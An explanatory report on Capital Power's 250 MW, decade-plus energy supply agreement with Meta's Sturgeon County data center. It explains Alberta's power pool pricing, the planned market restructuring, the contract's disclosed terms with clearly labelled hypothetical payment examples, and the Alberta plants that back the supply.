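# Capital Power's electricity supply agreement with Meta's Alberta data center

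## What did Capital Power and Meta agree, and how does Alberta's electricity market work?

Capital Power, an electricity producer based in Edmonton, has agreed to supply power to the data center that Meta is building just north of the city in Sturgeon County, Alberta. Capital Power (2026) announced the energy supply agreement on July 8, 2026. The company will provide 250 megawatts (MW) of capacity and energy for more than ten years, starting in the second half of 2028. Meta gives the size of the site as 1 gigawatt (1,000 MW), so the agreement covers about a quarter of it and Meta needs other sources for the rest.

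Capital Power is an independent power producer, meaning it owns power stations and sells their output but has no captive household customers. It has about 12 gigawatts of generating capacity at 34 sites in Canada and the United States, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Capital Power to be taken private by CPPIB, Apollo* (2026), a report on the C$14 billion takeover that the company accepted in December 2026. About 90% of the capacity runs on natural gas and about 60% of it is in the United States, according to Capital Power's *Powering Growth through Natural Gas* (2025), its investor day slides from December 2025. About 2.8 gigawatts are in Alberta, and the 250 megawatts for Meta are about 9% of that.

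Meta's project is much larger than the contract. On July 8, the day of Capital Power's announcement, Meta broke ground on what will be its first data center in Canada and its 33rd worldwide (Meta, 2026). The company expects to invest more than C$13 billion, or roughly US$9 billion by the conversion in Quartz (2026), and says the site will be its largest outside the United States. That sum excludes the AI chips and the power plant next door, according to the Government of Alberta's *By the numbers*. The campus covers 1,750 acres of Alberta's Industrial Heartland, an industrial zone. Meta expects about 3,000 construction workers at the peak and more than 300 permanent jobs afterward.

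The Government of Alberta's register of major projects shows construction of the data center continuing through 2029. Capital Power expects the site to start drawing power in the second half of 2028, so the first halls should be running while others are still under construction. The neighboring gas plant, Greenlight, will start around 2030, and BNN Bloomberg's *Meta data centre in Alberta to start up* (2026) reported that the data center will open before it. In its first years, the data center will therefore rely on the provincial grid and on plants that other companies already run.

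### How Alberta sets the price of electricity

A megawatt (MW) is a rate of electricity supply or use. A megawatt-hour (MWh) is the quantity supplied or used at a rate of one megawatt for one hour. A customer that draws 250 MW continuously uses 6,000 MWh in a day and about 2.19 million MWh in a year. The Capital Power contract equals about 2% of Alberta's record hourly demand, which was 12,785 MW on December 11, 2025, according to the Government of Alberta.

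In Alberta, private companies build power stations at their own risk and compete to sell the output through a single wholesale market, the power pool. The Alberta Electric System Operator (AESO) runs both the market and the grid. In the other nine provinces, central planners still largely decide what to build, according to the Canadian Climate Institute's *Alberta’s evolving electricity market*. Alberta once had a version of that system, in which three utilities each served their own territory and a regulator set their rates based on their costs.

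Producers send the AESO offers seven days before delivery, each with a quantity and a price, and can revise the price until shortly before delivery. The AESO sorts the offers for each hour from lowest to highest price into a list called the merit order. Its controllers work up the list until supply matches demand, and the last block of power they call on sets the price. The example below comes from the AESO's *Determining the Wholesale Market Price for Electricity* (2025), with a running total added.

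| Offer | Price per MWh | Quantity | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C$10 | 10 MW | 10 MW |
| 2 | C$20 | 20 MW | 30 MW |
| 3 | C$40 | 50 MW | 80 MW |
| 4 | C$50 | 55 MW | 135 MW |
| 5 | C$80 | 25 MW | 160 MW |

If demand is 80 MW, the controllers need all of the first three offers and the price is C$40. Every producer that is running receives C$40, including the one that was willing to sell at C$10. If demand then rises by 40 MW, the controllers take most of the fourth offer and the price for everyone becomes C$50. Over a full hour, the total bill rises from C$3,200 to C$6,000. The extra 40 MWh cost buyers C$2,800, or C$70 per MWh, because the higher price also applies to the 80 MWh they were already using. This is why a very large new customer affects people who have no contract with it. A new power plant that offers electricity at a low price pushes the market price down.

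Buyers can also take part in the ranking. They take power at any price unless they tell the AESO otherwise, but a factory may bid to cut its use once the price reaches a certain level. In the AESO's example, one customer has offered to cut its use by 25 MW at C$150. When all five supply offers are in use and demand rises a little further, the controllers call on that customer to cut back, and the price jumps to C$150.

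The AESO repeats this every minute. The average of the sixty results is the hour's pool price, which producers receive and wholesale buyers pay. If the one-minute price were C$40 for 45 minutes and C$150 for the other 15, the pool price would be C$67.50. The current rules cap the pool price at C$1,000. A customer buying 250 MW at the pool price would pay C$10,000 for an hour at C$40 and C$250,000 for an hour at the cap.

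Alberta has an "energy-only" market. Generators earn money for the energy they supply, according to the AESO's *Guide to understanding Alberta’s electricity market*, and there is no market-wide payment for having a plant ready. Some other markets have one, including PJM, the large market in the eastern United States where Capital Power also owns gas plants. The company's investor slides list a separate "capacity value" there on top of the margin on energy. Alberta generators can also earn money from the AESO for reserves and other services that keep the grid stable. But a gas plant that stands idle for most of a mild week earns little or nothing from the energy market for being available.

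In an energy-only market, owners recover a good part of the cost of building their plants in the hours when supply is tight. Producers may offer some of their output at a very high price in those hours, which raises the pool price for all buyers. The Utilities Consumer Advocate's *How Alberta's electricity generation market works* describes this practice, known as economic withholding. Whether one sees it as a necessary way to pay for power stations or as an abuse of scarcity, it makes producers' revenue and customers' costs uneven.

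### Why producers and large buyers sign private contracts

Most of Capital Power's Alberta gas capacity has been merchant generation, meaning output sold at market prices without a long-term contract. According to the company's investor slides, a change of C$5 per MWh in what its merchant plants in the province earn would move its adjusted EBITDA, a measure of operating earnings, by about C$70 million. Producers reduce such swings with hedges, deals that fix a price in advance for a later period. Hedged volumes tend to fall quickly for later years. As of December 2025, Capital Power had hedged 11.5 million MWh of Alberta power for 2026, 7 million for 2027 and 3.5 million for 2028. The Meta contract, which starts in 2028 and lasts more than ten years, extends well beyond these hedges.

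Private investors in Alberta bear the risk of a new power plant over its whole life, with no backing from customers, according to Mondaq's *The Alberta Electricity Market Today*, an older legal guide. In provinces with regulated utilities, customers usually cover approved costs through their rates. An Alberta producer that wants comparable security has to find a buyer willing to provide it.

A data center operator has reasons to sign a supply agreement. It wants to run its machines day and night, so it cannot easily cut its use when power is expensive, as some factories can. It also has to decide on a building worth billions of dollars years before the first power bill arrives. Capital Power's *Powering What's Next* (2026) describes an energy supply agreement as a fixed block of power and capacity at agreed terms, which secures the customer's supply and gives the producer predictable revenue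 from existing plants. A producer with a fixed price misses the gain if pool prices rise, and the customer overpays if they fall. Capital Power and Meta have kept private most of the terms that determine how they share this risk, but their contract includes a capacity payment, which Alberta's market does not offer.

The agreement does not change where the electricity flows. Mondaq's *New Opportunities in the Alberta Electricity Market* explains that power its producer does not use on site must pass through the pool, a trading platform that never buys or sells electricity itself. A private contract adds payments and obligations between the parties but does not replace the pool. Avik Dey, Capital Power's president and chief executive, was asked in BNN Bloomberg's *Investor Outlook* (2026) whether the data center would run entirely on natural gas. He said it would not, because Meta is connecting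 to the grid and no single source will physically supply it. Gas plants do provide most of the province's power, so much of the electricity that reaches the site will still come from them, regardless of who owns them.

### What the AESO decides, and what it leaves to others

The AESO's controllers decide from minute to minute which plants run. The AESO also settles accounts between buyers and sellers, plans the transmission network and determines how large users may connect to it. The connection rules are important to data centers because the AESO has put an interim cap of 1,200 MW on new large connections.

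The pool price follows from the offers, not from a decision by the Alberta Electric System Operator. The operator also doesn't choose which power stations get built or pick Meta's suppliers. A connection allows a customer to draw power from the grid up to a certain level, but the customer must still pay for that power, either at the pool price or through a contract with a supplier such as Capital Power. Permission to connect and a deal to buy power come from different parties, though people often confuse the two.

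Several other bodies share the work. Transmission companies build and operate the lines that the AESO plans. The Alberta Utilities Commission, the regulator, rules on applications for new lines and power plants. In March 2026 it closed an application for a data center's power plant because the filing was incomplete, and the developer resubmitted it a month later. The Market Surveillance Administrator monitors companies' conduct in the market, and only it can propose that the commission fine them. Local councils decide land use. Rocky View County, near Calgary, rejected a 1,100-acre data center campus in September 2025.

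The market that Meta joins in 2028 will not be quite the one described above. The AESO is preparing what it calls the Restructured Energy Market, and Alberta's government approved the rules in March 2026. The new design keeps the principle of competitive offers, according to the AESO's *Electricity Framework Transition*, but it changes a good deal around that principle. Ruppa Louissaint, the AESO's director of markets, sets out the main changes in *Alberta’s grid in transition*:

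- The AESO will settle payments every five minutes instead of every hour.
- Producers will receive a price that depends on where they are on the grid, while most customers will go on paying one price across Alberta. Eligible large customers get a single chance to choose their local price instead.
- The highest price a producer may ask will rise from C$999.99 to C$1,500 per MWh, and to C$2,000 by 2032. In a severe shortage the market price itself could reach C$3,000, three times the present cap.
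- Producers will be able to earn money from a new reserve product, for capacity that can increase its output within 30 minutes.

Louissaint expected the change to begin in mid-2027. The AESO has since moved it to the second quarter of 2028, according to the timetable in its *IT Systems*, with an early version of the software due in January 2027 and joint trials starting in the third quarter of that year. Preparations were still at an early stage in late October 2026, when the AESO asked companies how far they had got in setting up a program to prepare for the new market (*REM Market Participant Readiness*, 2026).

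If the timetable holds, the new market rules will take effect just before Capital Power starts supplying Meta, and the whole contract will run under rules that were untested when the companies signed it. If the rules are delayed again by a few months, the contract will start under the old rules and switch to the new ones soon afterward. A higher price cap makes protection from price spikes worth more to a buyer. It also makes an outage more expensive for a producer that has promised a fixed block of energy and might have to buy replacement power.

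### From memorandum to signed contract

By Dey's own account, the work goes back about three years. In the BNN Bloomberg interview, the morning after the July announcement, the chief executive praised the "courage and creativity" staff had shown over that time in helping to bring the project about, but did not say when the talks with Meta began. In the Government of Alberta's *Meta makes historic investment in Alberta* (2026), the technology minister, Nate Glubish, describes two years of promoting the province to the world's biggest technology companies.

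For part of that period, Capital Power was publicly pursuing a different project, a data center campus beside its Genesee power station, southwest of Edmonton. In its *Written Submission for the Pre-Budget Consultations* (August 2025), the company asked the federal government to designate the campus a project of national significance and to withdraw or revise its Clean Electricity Regulations, which restricted new gas-fired generation after 2035. Hemmadi (2025) mentions in the business publication The Logic that Capital Power was also in a dispute over how the AESO allocated grid capacity.

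On November 27, 2025, Prime Minister Mark Carney and Alberta's premier, Danielle Smith, signed an energy accord that suspended the regulations in the province. Capital Power announced its data center deal 13 days later, and The Deep Dive's *Capital Power Secures 250MW Data Center Deal Following Ottawa-Alberta Energy Agreement* highlights the sequence. A link is plausible, because a contract that starts in 2028 and lasts more than ten years runs past 2035. But the timing is weak evidence, because companies rarely negotiate a binding document of this size in under two weeks, and this one relied on existing plants, whereas the restriction fell mainly on new ones.

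On December 10, 2025, Capital Power (2025) announced a binding memorandum of understanding with an "investment grade data centre developer", meaning one that credit rating agencies consider unlikely to default. The memorandum committed the two sides to negotiate a full contract and already contained most of its eventual terms: 250 MW, a term of at least ten years, a start in 2028 and the backing of the company's Alberta plants. If the parties failed to reach a final agreement, Capital Power would receive a termination fee of an undisclosed amount. The fee gave the developer a reason to complete the agreement and gave Capital Power some compensation for reserving the capacity in the meantime.

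Dey said that confidentiality agreements prevented Capital Power from naming the developer, and that the company would be one of several producing power for the project, according to a Stockwatch (2025) summary of the Globe and Mail's coverage. The need for several producers was an early sign that the project would require far more than 250 MW. BNN Bloomberg's report on the memorandum, *Capital Power to pursue U.S. acquisitions, negotiate Alberta data centre deal*, includes the company's earlier description of Genesee as an ideal fit for a data center, so some readers may have assumed the project would be there. Meta's site is on the other side of Edmonton.

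When Capital Power (2026) reported its annual results on March 4, 2026, it still listed a memorandum with an unnamed developer. On July 2, the owners of Greenlight committed to building the plant. On July 8, Meta broke ground, the province held a news conference, and Capital Power published the main terms of the signed contract, naming Meta. The quantity was the same as in December, but the start date had narrowed from 2028 to the second half of that year, and the memorandum's "electricity supply agreement" had become an "energy supply agreement".

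The contract leaves Capital Power free to pursue its older plan for Genesee. In an interview on the day of the takeover announcement, Dey said the site could support up to 2 gigawatts of data centers within four years, twice the initial scale of Meta's campus (Potkins, 2026, *Capital Power deal means a lot more energy for Alberta data-centre development*). The company had earlier requested grid connections for two projects there with a combined demand of 1.5 gigawatts. Dey said the company was in talks with several hyperscalers, the companies that run the world's largest data centers, but did not name them.

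## What are the terms of the contract, and how would payments work?

Capital Power has published the contract's main terms but not its price. It announced on July 8 that it will supply 250 MW for more than ten years, starting in the second half of 2028. The buyer is the parent company, Meta Platforms, Inc., whose credit ratings the announcement lists as AA- from S&P and Aa3 from Moody's. Meta will pay for having generation available (a capacity payment) and for each megawatt-hour (an energy payment). Capital Power's entire Alberta portfolio backs the supply. On Capital Power's (2026) conference call of July 29, chief executive Avik Dey said the agreement needs no capital investment and "does not encumber any of our assets", meaning that the company has not pledged any particular power station to Meta.

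### What the disclosed terms do for each side

Capital Power has sold Meta a fixed block of about 2.19 million MWh a year, one of several types of contract available to large Alberta customers. Capital Power's *Energy Marketing & Origination* page, for businesses that need more than 1 MW, also lists index-based supply, where the price moves with the market, and load-following supply, where the agreed terms apply to whatever the customer uses. A customer with a block normally buys any extra power elsewhere and sells back any surplus. With a block of 250 MW, Meta would have to buy another 150 MW if its site were drawing 400 MW, and would have a surplus of 50 MW if it were drawing 200 MW.

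The contract will last until at least the second half of 2038. Meta gets known terms for a decade in a market whose rules are about to change, but its commitment could outlast its need for the computing capacity. Capital Power gets income it can show lenders and rating agencies. In March, Dey told analysts on Capital Power's annual results call that the company keeps at least 60% of its business under contract to protect its investment-grade rating, and that the share was then near 75%.

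Meta's credit ratings are each the fourth-highest on their agency's scale. They matter to Capital Power because the contract's value depends on Meta paying for the full term. Ratings can change over ten years, though, and neither company has disclosed whether Meta would have to post security after a downgrade.

The 2028 start is possible because the power stations already exist. A buyer that wanted a new gas plant would probably have to wait longer, as Meta must for Greenlight, next door to its site. Because the deal requires no new investment from Capital Power, anything Meta pays above what the same output would have earned in the market is extra profit. Dey told BNN Bloomberg that the company is getting no incentives from the Alberta government for the deal.

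### Why the contract is not tied to one plant

The Alberta contract is not tied to a specific plant, so Capital Power can meet it with electricity from any of its plants in the province or from the market. Many long-term power contracts do name a plant. In June 2025, for example, Meta signed a 20-year agreement with the American power company Constellation covering the Clinton nuclear plant in Illinois, which has a capacity of about 1,121 MW. The specific plant matters to Meta in that agreement, which starts in June 2027, because the company wants to count Clinton's emissions-free output toward its climate goals.

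If a turbine breaks down, Meta keeps its supply because Capital Power still owes it the full block. Capital Power can also shut a plant for maintenance, run whichever unit is cheapest that day, or offer another customer a contract tied to Genesee, its largest Alberta station. But Meta has no claim on the output of a specific plant and relies on Capital Power's general ability to fulfill the contract.

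TransAlta, a rival Alberta producer, plans instead to supply a data center at one of its own power plants. BNN Bloomberg's *TransAlta signs data centre deal with CPP Investments and Brookfield* (2026) describes a memorandum for about 230 MW, potentially growing to 1,000 MW, at the Keephills plant. The initial quantity is close to Meta's 250 MW.

Capital Power has disclosed more about what its plant-specific contracts in the United States pay than about its agreement with Meta. Arlington Valley, its gas plant in Arizona, has a summer tolling agreement. Under such agreements, the buyer typically supplies the gas, and so bears the fuel cost, and pays the owner to turn it into electricity. In March the company said it had extended the agreement through 2038 at a price 140% above the existing contract, and had agreed to add 35 MW of capacity. In April, Capital Power (2026) said the changes would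 add about US$70 million a year in capacity payments by 2032, compared with 2025. The company did not name that customer. It has named Meta but has not disclosed how much Meta will pay.

### A hypothetical year of payments

The figures below are invented to show how the two payments work together and are not estimates of what Meta will pay. Suppose the capacity payment is C$20,000 per megawatt per month, the energy payment is C$35 per MWh, and Meta pays for energy only when it uses it.

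| | Meta uses the full block | Meta uses 60% of it |
|---|---|---|
| Energy used in the year | 2.19 million MWh | 1.31 million MWh |
| Capacity payment | C$60 million | C$60 million |
| Energy payment | C$77 million | C$46 million |
| Total | C$137 million | C$106 million |
| Average cost per MWh | C$62 | C$81 |

In the second case, Meta uses 40% less electricity, but its bill falls by only about 22%. The capacity payment stays at C$60 million because Capital Power has kept the same generation available. Meta spreads that sum over fewer megawatt-hours, so each one costs more when the data center is underused.

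The capacity payment protects the seller's revenue when the data center uses less electricity. A contract with only an energy price would have to charge about C$62 per MWh to bring in the same C$137 million at full use. At 60% use, that energy-only contract would bring in C$82 million, C$24 million less than the one with a capacity payment.

The difference in profit is larger still. Suppose fuel and other running costs come to C$30 per MWh. With the capacity payment, Capital Power has about C$71 million left after those costs at full use and C$67 million at 60% use. With the energy-only price, it has the same C$71 million at full use but only C$43 million at 60% use. This comparison somewhat overstates the risk of the energy-only price, because Capital Power could sell the unused energy to the pool and recover part of the loss. But it would then depend on market prices for that energy, which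 the contract was meant to avoid.

The phrase "fixed block" may mean the contract has a stricter take-or-pay clause, under which Meta pays for all 2.19 million MWh whether or not it uses them. At 60% use, Meta would still owe C$137 million, but it would have 876,000 MWh to sell. Selling them at an average pool price of C$40 per MWh would bring in C$35 million, reducing its net cost to C$102 million. At C$20 per MWh, it would get back about C$18 million, for a net cost of C$119 million. In this example, Meta does better under take-or-pay only if it can sell the surplus for more than the C$35 per MWh it paid.

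For Meta, the capacity payment works rather like an insurance premium. Meta pays C$60 million a year for the right to buy energy at C$35, even when Alberta's market price is several hundred dollars.

### How the money moves when all power goes through the pool

Capital Power's plants sell into Alberta's power pool and Meta will draw from the grid, so the two companies need a way to settle at their agreed price instead of the hourly pool price. A common method is a contract for differences. Each company trades with the pool at the pool price, and afterward one pays the other the difference between that price and the contract price.

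The next table uses the same invented energy price of C$35 and a single hour in which Meta uses the full 250 MWh.

| Pool price per MWh | Meta pays the pool | Payment between the companies | Meta's net energy cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| C$20 | C$5,000 | Meta pays Capital Power C$3,750 | C$8,750 |
| C$35 | C$8,750 | None | C$8,750 |
| C$150 | C$37,500 | Capital Power pays Meta C$28,750 | C$8,750 |
| C$1,000 | C$250,000 | Capital Power pays Meta C$241,250 | C$8,750 |

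Meta's energy cost is the same in every row. The capacity payment comes on top, at C$5 million a month.

Capital Power's financial exposure depends on whether its plants are running. At a pool price of C$1,000 per MWh, a plant producing 250 MW earns C$250,000 in an hour. The company passes C$241,250 to Meta and keeps C$8,750. If the plant is out of service and nothing else in the fleet can replace it, Capital Power owes Meta the same C$241,250 with no pool revenue to cover it. Under Alberta's new market rules, the price could reach C$3,000 in a severe shortage, which would raise the payment for that hour to C$741,250.

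Capital Power can benefit from low prices. If strong wind pushes the pool price down to C$20 per MWh, a gas plant that costs C$30 per MWh to run would lose money by running. Capital Power can idle it, let cheaper producers supply the grid, and still collect C$3,750 from Meta for that hour. A contract for differences fixes a price for a quantity of energy, but it doesn't require the seller's plants to match their output to the data center's demand.

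Alberta also allows net settlement. The two companies would notify the AESO of the quantity traded, and the AESO would subtract it from both accounts. Meta would then pay Capital Power the C$8,750 directly. The result is the same as in the table, but less money passes through the pool. The companies have not disclosed which method they will use.

Producers will receive local prices in the new market, which complicates settlement. Suppose Capital Power's plants earn an average of C$38 per MWh at their locations and Meta pays a provincial price of C$42. If the contract settles against Meta's price, Capital Power loses C$4 on each MWh, or nearly C$9 million over a year. If it settles against the price at the plants, Meta bears the C$4 difference. Lawyers drafting a contract in 2026 for delivery from 2028 would have had good reason to address this, but the terms are private.

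### The price and the cost of new entry

The closest thing to a public discussion of the price came on the July 29 call. Maurice Choy, an RBC Capital Markets analyst, asked how the contracted price compared with forward prices, meaning what traders were then paying for Alberta power in future years. Choy also asked how a discount, if there was one, related to any risks and costs that Meta had agreed to bear.

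Dey gave no figure, but he said the contract reflects both Capital Power's own view of where the long-term cost of new entry is heading and "appropriate risk sharing" between the two companies. He also said that forward prices did not fully capture the company's outlook because there is so little trading in the later years.

The cost of new entry is the revenue a new power plant would need to justify building it. The capacity payment in the example, C$20,000 per megawatt per month, is C$240,000 per megawatt a year. If investors need an annual return of 10% of what they spend, that payment would support a plant costing C$2.4 million per megawatt, or C$600 million for 250 MW. If construction costs rise by a fifth, the plant needs C$24,000 per megawatt per month. The owner of an existing plant doesn't have to pay those construction costs, but can point to the higher figure when negotiating because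 it is roughly what the customer would have to pay for an alternative.

In March, Dey said Capital Power's contract talks now start from the cost of replacing a plant rather than from recovering the cost of the existing one, as they used to. In July its chief financial officer, Kevin MacIntosh, said the cost of new entry had crept up over the previous six months. Gas turbine prices are part of the reason. The Canadian Press' *Canadian electrical utility reports $67M in Q3 net income* (2026) cites a forecast by the consulting firm Wood Mackenzie that turbine prices would be 195% higher by the end of 2027 than in 2019. Orders worldwide stood at 110 gigawatts at the end of 2025, while factories could make 60 to 70 gigawatts. By November 2026, Dey was seeing more unused turbines for sale, but sellers were still asking high prices and he thought it too early to call this a lasting change.

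Dey's answers together suggest that Meta is paying more than the forward prices of the time, at least for the later years. He did not say so, and as a chief executive talking to investors, he has an interest in making the price sound good. The contract is also hard to compare with forward prices because they cover only energy, while Meta is paying for energy and capacity. If Meta covers the gas bill, the contract could have a low headline price and still be worth more to Capital Power than one with a high fixed price.

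Meta might have accepted a premium to get power sooner. At the end of the same Capital Power call (2026), Mark Jarvi of CIBC asked whether customers were getting closer to agreeing on price. Dey replied that price had mattered less than "speed to power", the time it takes to get a data center connected and supplied. In his view, any producer that could guarantee a start date could sign a contract very quickly. Capital Power could offer existing plants for 2028, and few other producers could promise 250 MW so soon.

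None of the analysts on the call gave a figure for the contract price, and no estimate is known to have been published since. The price will be hard to work out from Capital Power's future accounts because the company sells a lot of other power in Alberta.

### What the companies have not disclosed

Most of the missing terms would decide who pays when something goes wrong, and the largest risk is probably a rise in the gas price. If a plant burns 7 gigajoules of gas per MWh, an increase of C$1 per gigajoule would add C$7 per MWh to its running cost, or about C$15 million a year over 2.19 million MWh. Meta would bear this cost if the energy payment moves with the gas price, but Capital Power would bear it if the payment is fixed and it hasn't bought its gas in advance.

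The same question applies to carbon costs, which were unusually uncertain while the companies were negotiating. In signing their energy accord in November 2025, Ottawa and Alberta were trying to repair what Bloomberg Government's *Canada Is Open for AI Data Centers After Carney Shift on Energy* (2025) called the province's "faltering carbon-pricing system". On the July call, National Bank analyst Patrick Kenny spoke of "clarity on the carbon tax now into the next decade". Capital Power and Meta therefore knew more about these costs when they signed the contract than when they signed the memorandum in December. But the contract will run to at least 2038, through several elections, so a clause on changes in the law could be worth a lot to whichever company it protects.

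"Greater than 10 years" could mean 11 years or 20. At the hypothetical C$137 million a year, the contract would bring in about C$1.4 billion over 10 years or about C$2.1 billion over 15. Capital Power has not said whether either side can extend the contract or leave it early. It also has not confirmed whether Meta must pay for energy it does not take.

Delay is a concern because the data center will still be partly under construction when the contract starts. The capacity payment might begin on a fixed date or only when Meta's first halls are ready, and the block might start at 250 MW or build up to it. In the example, six months without a capacity payment would cost Capital Power C$30 million, less whatever extra it earned by selling the power elsewhere. The only protection Capital Power has made public is the termination fee in its December memorandum, which no longer applies now that the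 two sides have signed. The final contract may or may not contain something similar.

Capital Power is being taken over, and some contracts let a customer object, renegotiate or leave if its supplier gets a new owner. Whether Meta's contract does so is not public. According to CFi.CN's *AI电力需求激增 机构140亿加元收购发电巨头* (2026), a Chinese financial news report, the buyers expect to complete the purchase in the second half of 2027, about a year before the supply to Meta begins. They have also promised to keep the company's investment-grade credit rating, which should reassure Meta, since it has no claim on a particular plant. The Canadian Press' *CPP Investments and Apollo Funds sign deal to buy Capital Power* (2026) adds that Capital Power will remain a stand-alone company and that its current managers should stay, so Meta would be dealing with largely the same people.

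Capital Power owns wind farms in Alberta as well as gas plants, but it has not said whether Meta receives any environmental credits from the wind farms. Wind and solar farms can earn these credits separately from the electricity they produce, and companies can buy them to support claims about their emissions. The 250 MW block should not count as renewable power without evidence that Meta receives the credits.

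### The risks Capital Power names

Canadian companies that publish forecasts must warn investors about what could make them wrong. The first risk in Capital Power's July 8 announcement is "Meta's completion of a data centre as contemplated in the ESA [energy supply agreement]". It also comes first in the longer list published with the company's second-quarter results (Capital Power, 2026). Such lists are not necessarily ordered by the size of the risk, but this risk is the most specific to the deal. Meta had only just broken ground on the site when Capital Power first listed this risk.

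If Meta finished late or built less than planned, Capital Power would be in a better position than a company that had borrowed money to build a plant for the data center, because its existing power stations would keep selling to the pool as they do today. It would lose the steady income and the difference between Meta's payments and the market price. Any compensation would depend on the contract's undisclosed terms.

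Changes in electricity, gas and carbon prices come next in the July list. The agreed price removes much of the electricity price risk for the contracted block. The company also lists political and regulatory changes, including changes to climate, tax and market-structure laws. The law firm McCarthy Tétrault wrote in its *Power Perspectives 2026 Alberta Regional Overview* (2026) that the final design of the new market had made conditions more certain, but the firm expected further changes in 2026 that could broadly affect companies in the sector.

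The last risk in the July list is power station availability. Across Capital Power's whole fleet, including its American plants, availability was 87% in the second quarter of 2026, down from 93% a year earlier. Spring is a common time for maintenance, and the company was doing a lot of planned work, so the figure isn't evidence that the fleet is in poor condition. Still, a single plant would be a weak basis for this contract. A 250 MW unit that was available 87% of the time over a full year would fall about 285,000 MWh short of the block. Capital Power would have to supply the rest from its other Alberta plants or buy it from the pool, quite possibly when prices were high.

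## Which power plants stand behind the agreement?

The data center will draw on "the market in Alberta", as Dey put it in BNN Bloomberg's *Meta deal positions Alberta as AI infrastructure hub*, not only on the plants that back the contract. Capital Power's fleet affects whether the company can supply the electricity it promised, but estimating the emissions from Meta's electricity use requires looking at the whole grid.

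### Capital Power's Alberta fleet

The capacities below come from Capital Power's *2025 Annual Information Form* (2026), a filing for investors, and the output figures come from its *2025 Plant results YTD* (2026). For jointly owned plants, both sources include only Capital Power's share.

| Power station | Type | Capital Power's stake | Capacity (MW) | 2025 output (million MWh) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
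| Genesee 1 and 2 | Gas, combined cycle | 100% | 1,332 | 10.43 (with Genesee 3) |
| Genesee 3 | Gas, steam | 100% | 525 | Included above |
| Shepard | Gas, combined cycle | 50% | 440 | 2.74 |
| Clover Bar | Gas, simple cycle, and 2 MW of landfill gas | 100% | 245 | 0.43 |
| Joffre | Gas, cogeneration | 40% | 192 | 0.68 |
| Whitla | Wind | 100% | 353 | 1.10 |
| Halkirk 1 | Wind | 100% | 150 | 0.44 |
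| Halkirk 2 | Wind, opened December 2025 | 100% | 122 | 0.04 |
| Clydesdale | Solar | 100% | 75 | 0.15 |
| Strathmore | Solar | 100% | 41 | 0.08 |
| Total | | | 3,475 | 16.08 |

A combined-cycle plant burns gas in a turbine and uses the exhaust heat to make steam for a second turbine. A simple-cycle plant has no second turbine, so it gets less electricity from its fuel, but it can start quickly when prices rise. A cogeneration plant supplies a nearby factory with steam as well as electricity.

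Meta's 250 MW is about 7% of the fleet's capacity, or about 9% of the gas plants' capacity. The full block comes to 2.19 million MWh a year, about 14% of the fleet's 2025 output. Its share of output is higher than its share of capacity because the block is the same in every hour, while the plants ran at about half their capacity on average.

Some of the gas capacity already has a buyer. ENMAX, Calgary's city-owned utility, owns the other half of Shepard and pays Capital Power a fixed charge for half of Capital Power's share until 2035. That leaves Capital Power with 220 MW to sell. TransAlta runs Joffre, which stands at a petrochemical complex owned by NOVA Chemicals. NOVA uses an average of 125 MW of the plant's 480 MW. If the plant's owners supply that power in proportion to their stakes, Capital Power has about 142 MW left to sell. A grid limit also holds Genesee to 1,398 MW in normal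 conditions.

After these deductions, Capital Power has about 2,000 MW of gas capacity, eight times Meta's block. If it lost one of Genesee's three units, it would still have about six times Meta's block. An outage of the whole Genesee station, which produced 65% of the company's Alberta output in 2025, would leave about 600 MW available from the other gas plants. That is slightly less than Meta's block plus the roughly 400 MW that Capital Power had already hedged for 2028, so the company would probably have to buy power from the pool.

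In 2025, Genesee was available 93% of the time, Shepard and Joffre 99%, and Clover Bar 74%. In October 2025, Capital Power (2025) said it was extending the outages planned for Genesee 1 and 2 in the second quarter of 2026, and described this as typical for newly installed turbines. It expected outage days across its Canadian gas and storage plants to rise by about 40% in 2026. The company is also in a dispute with a contractor over construction work at Genesee, and the dispute had cost it C$2 million in legal fees by mid-2026, according to Capital Power (2026). The two main units will have run in their present form for less than four years when the contract starts, though neither the maintenance nor the dispute is evidence that the station will be unreliable in 2028.

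### What the grid runs on

Alberta's grid depends mainly on gas. The table uses figures from the AESO's *2025 Annual Market Statistics* (2026).

| Source | Capacity at the end of 2025 (MW) | Share of 2025 generation |
|---|---|---|
| Gas, cogeneration | 6,104 | 40% |
| Gas, combined cycle | 3,974 | 27% |
| Gas, steam | 3,078 | 8% |
| Gas, simple cycle | 984 | 2% |
| Wind | 5,684 | 15% |
| Solar | 1,850 | 4% |
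| Hydro | 899 | 2% |
| Other, including storage | 669 | 2% |

Gas plants generated 76.8% of the electricity, and wind, solar and hydro together generated 21.0%. The rest came mostly from small sources such as biomass. Alberta has burned no coal for power since mid-2024. Total capacity has barely changed since the end of 2025. It was 23,393 MW on July 30, 2026, according to the Government of Alberta. Capital Power owns about 15% of it.

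The mix varies widely from hour to hour. Wind met 45% of Alberta's demand in its best hour of 2025, but wind farms produced less than a tenth of their capacity in about a fifth of all hours. One such lull lasted 62 hours. A data center that runs day and night would have relied almost entirely on gas during that time, especially after dark.

### Genesee after coal

Genesee was a coal-fired station with its own mine. Capital Power rebuilt (or "repowered") units 1 and 2 around new Mitsubishi gas turbines and converted unit 3, which dates from 2005, to burn gas. The station stopped burning coal in June 2024, more than five years before Alberta's deadline. Units 1 and 2 began running as combined-cycle plants that November and December, and the company describes them as the most efficient of their kind in Canada. Alberta's government compensates Capital Power each year until 2030 for leaving coal.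 The 2024 payment was C$50 million, according to Capital Power (2026).

Capital Power says the rebuild added 512 MW of capacity and cut the station's carbon dioxide emissions by 3.4 million tonnes a year. The company had also planned a C$2.4 billion project to capture carbon dioxide from the new units and store it underground. It dropped the project in May 2024, saying the technology would work but the project wouldn't be economical. The gas plants behind the Meta contract will release their carbon dioxide into the air unless the company revives the plan.

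#### The 466 MW limit

Units 1 and 2 can each produce 666 MW, but a rule called the Most Severe Single Contingency normally limits each to sending 466 MW to the grid. The rule sets the largest sudden loss of supply that Alberta's grid can safely absorb. Supply and demand on a grid must match at every moment, so if a large unit fails, other plants and imports from neighboring grids have to fill the gap within seconds. If the gap is too large, automatic systems start cutting off customers to prevent a wider blackout.

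A loss of 466 MW equals about 4.5% of Alberta's average demand in 2025, and a loss of 666 MW would be about 6.5%. Alberta's grid is fairly small and has limited connections to British Columbia, Montana and Saskatchewan. When it has to operate without outside support, the limit drops to 425 MW.

The company's annual filing applies the limit to all three units. Unit 3 loses at most 59 MW, but the exact amount is unclear because the filing lists its capacity as 525 MW in one place and 480 MW in another. Units 1 and 2 together lose 400 MW, which is most of the capacity the rebuild added and more than the Meta contract.

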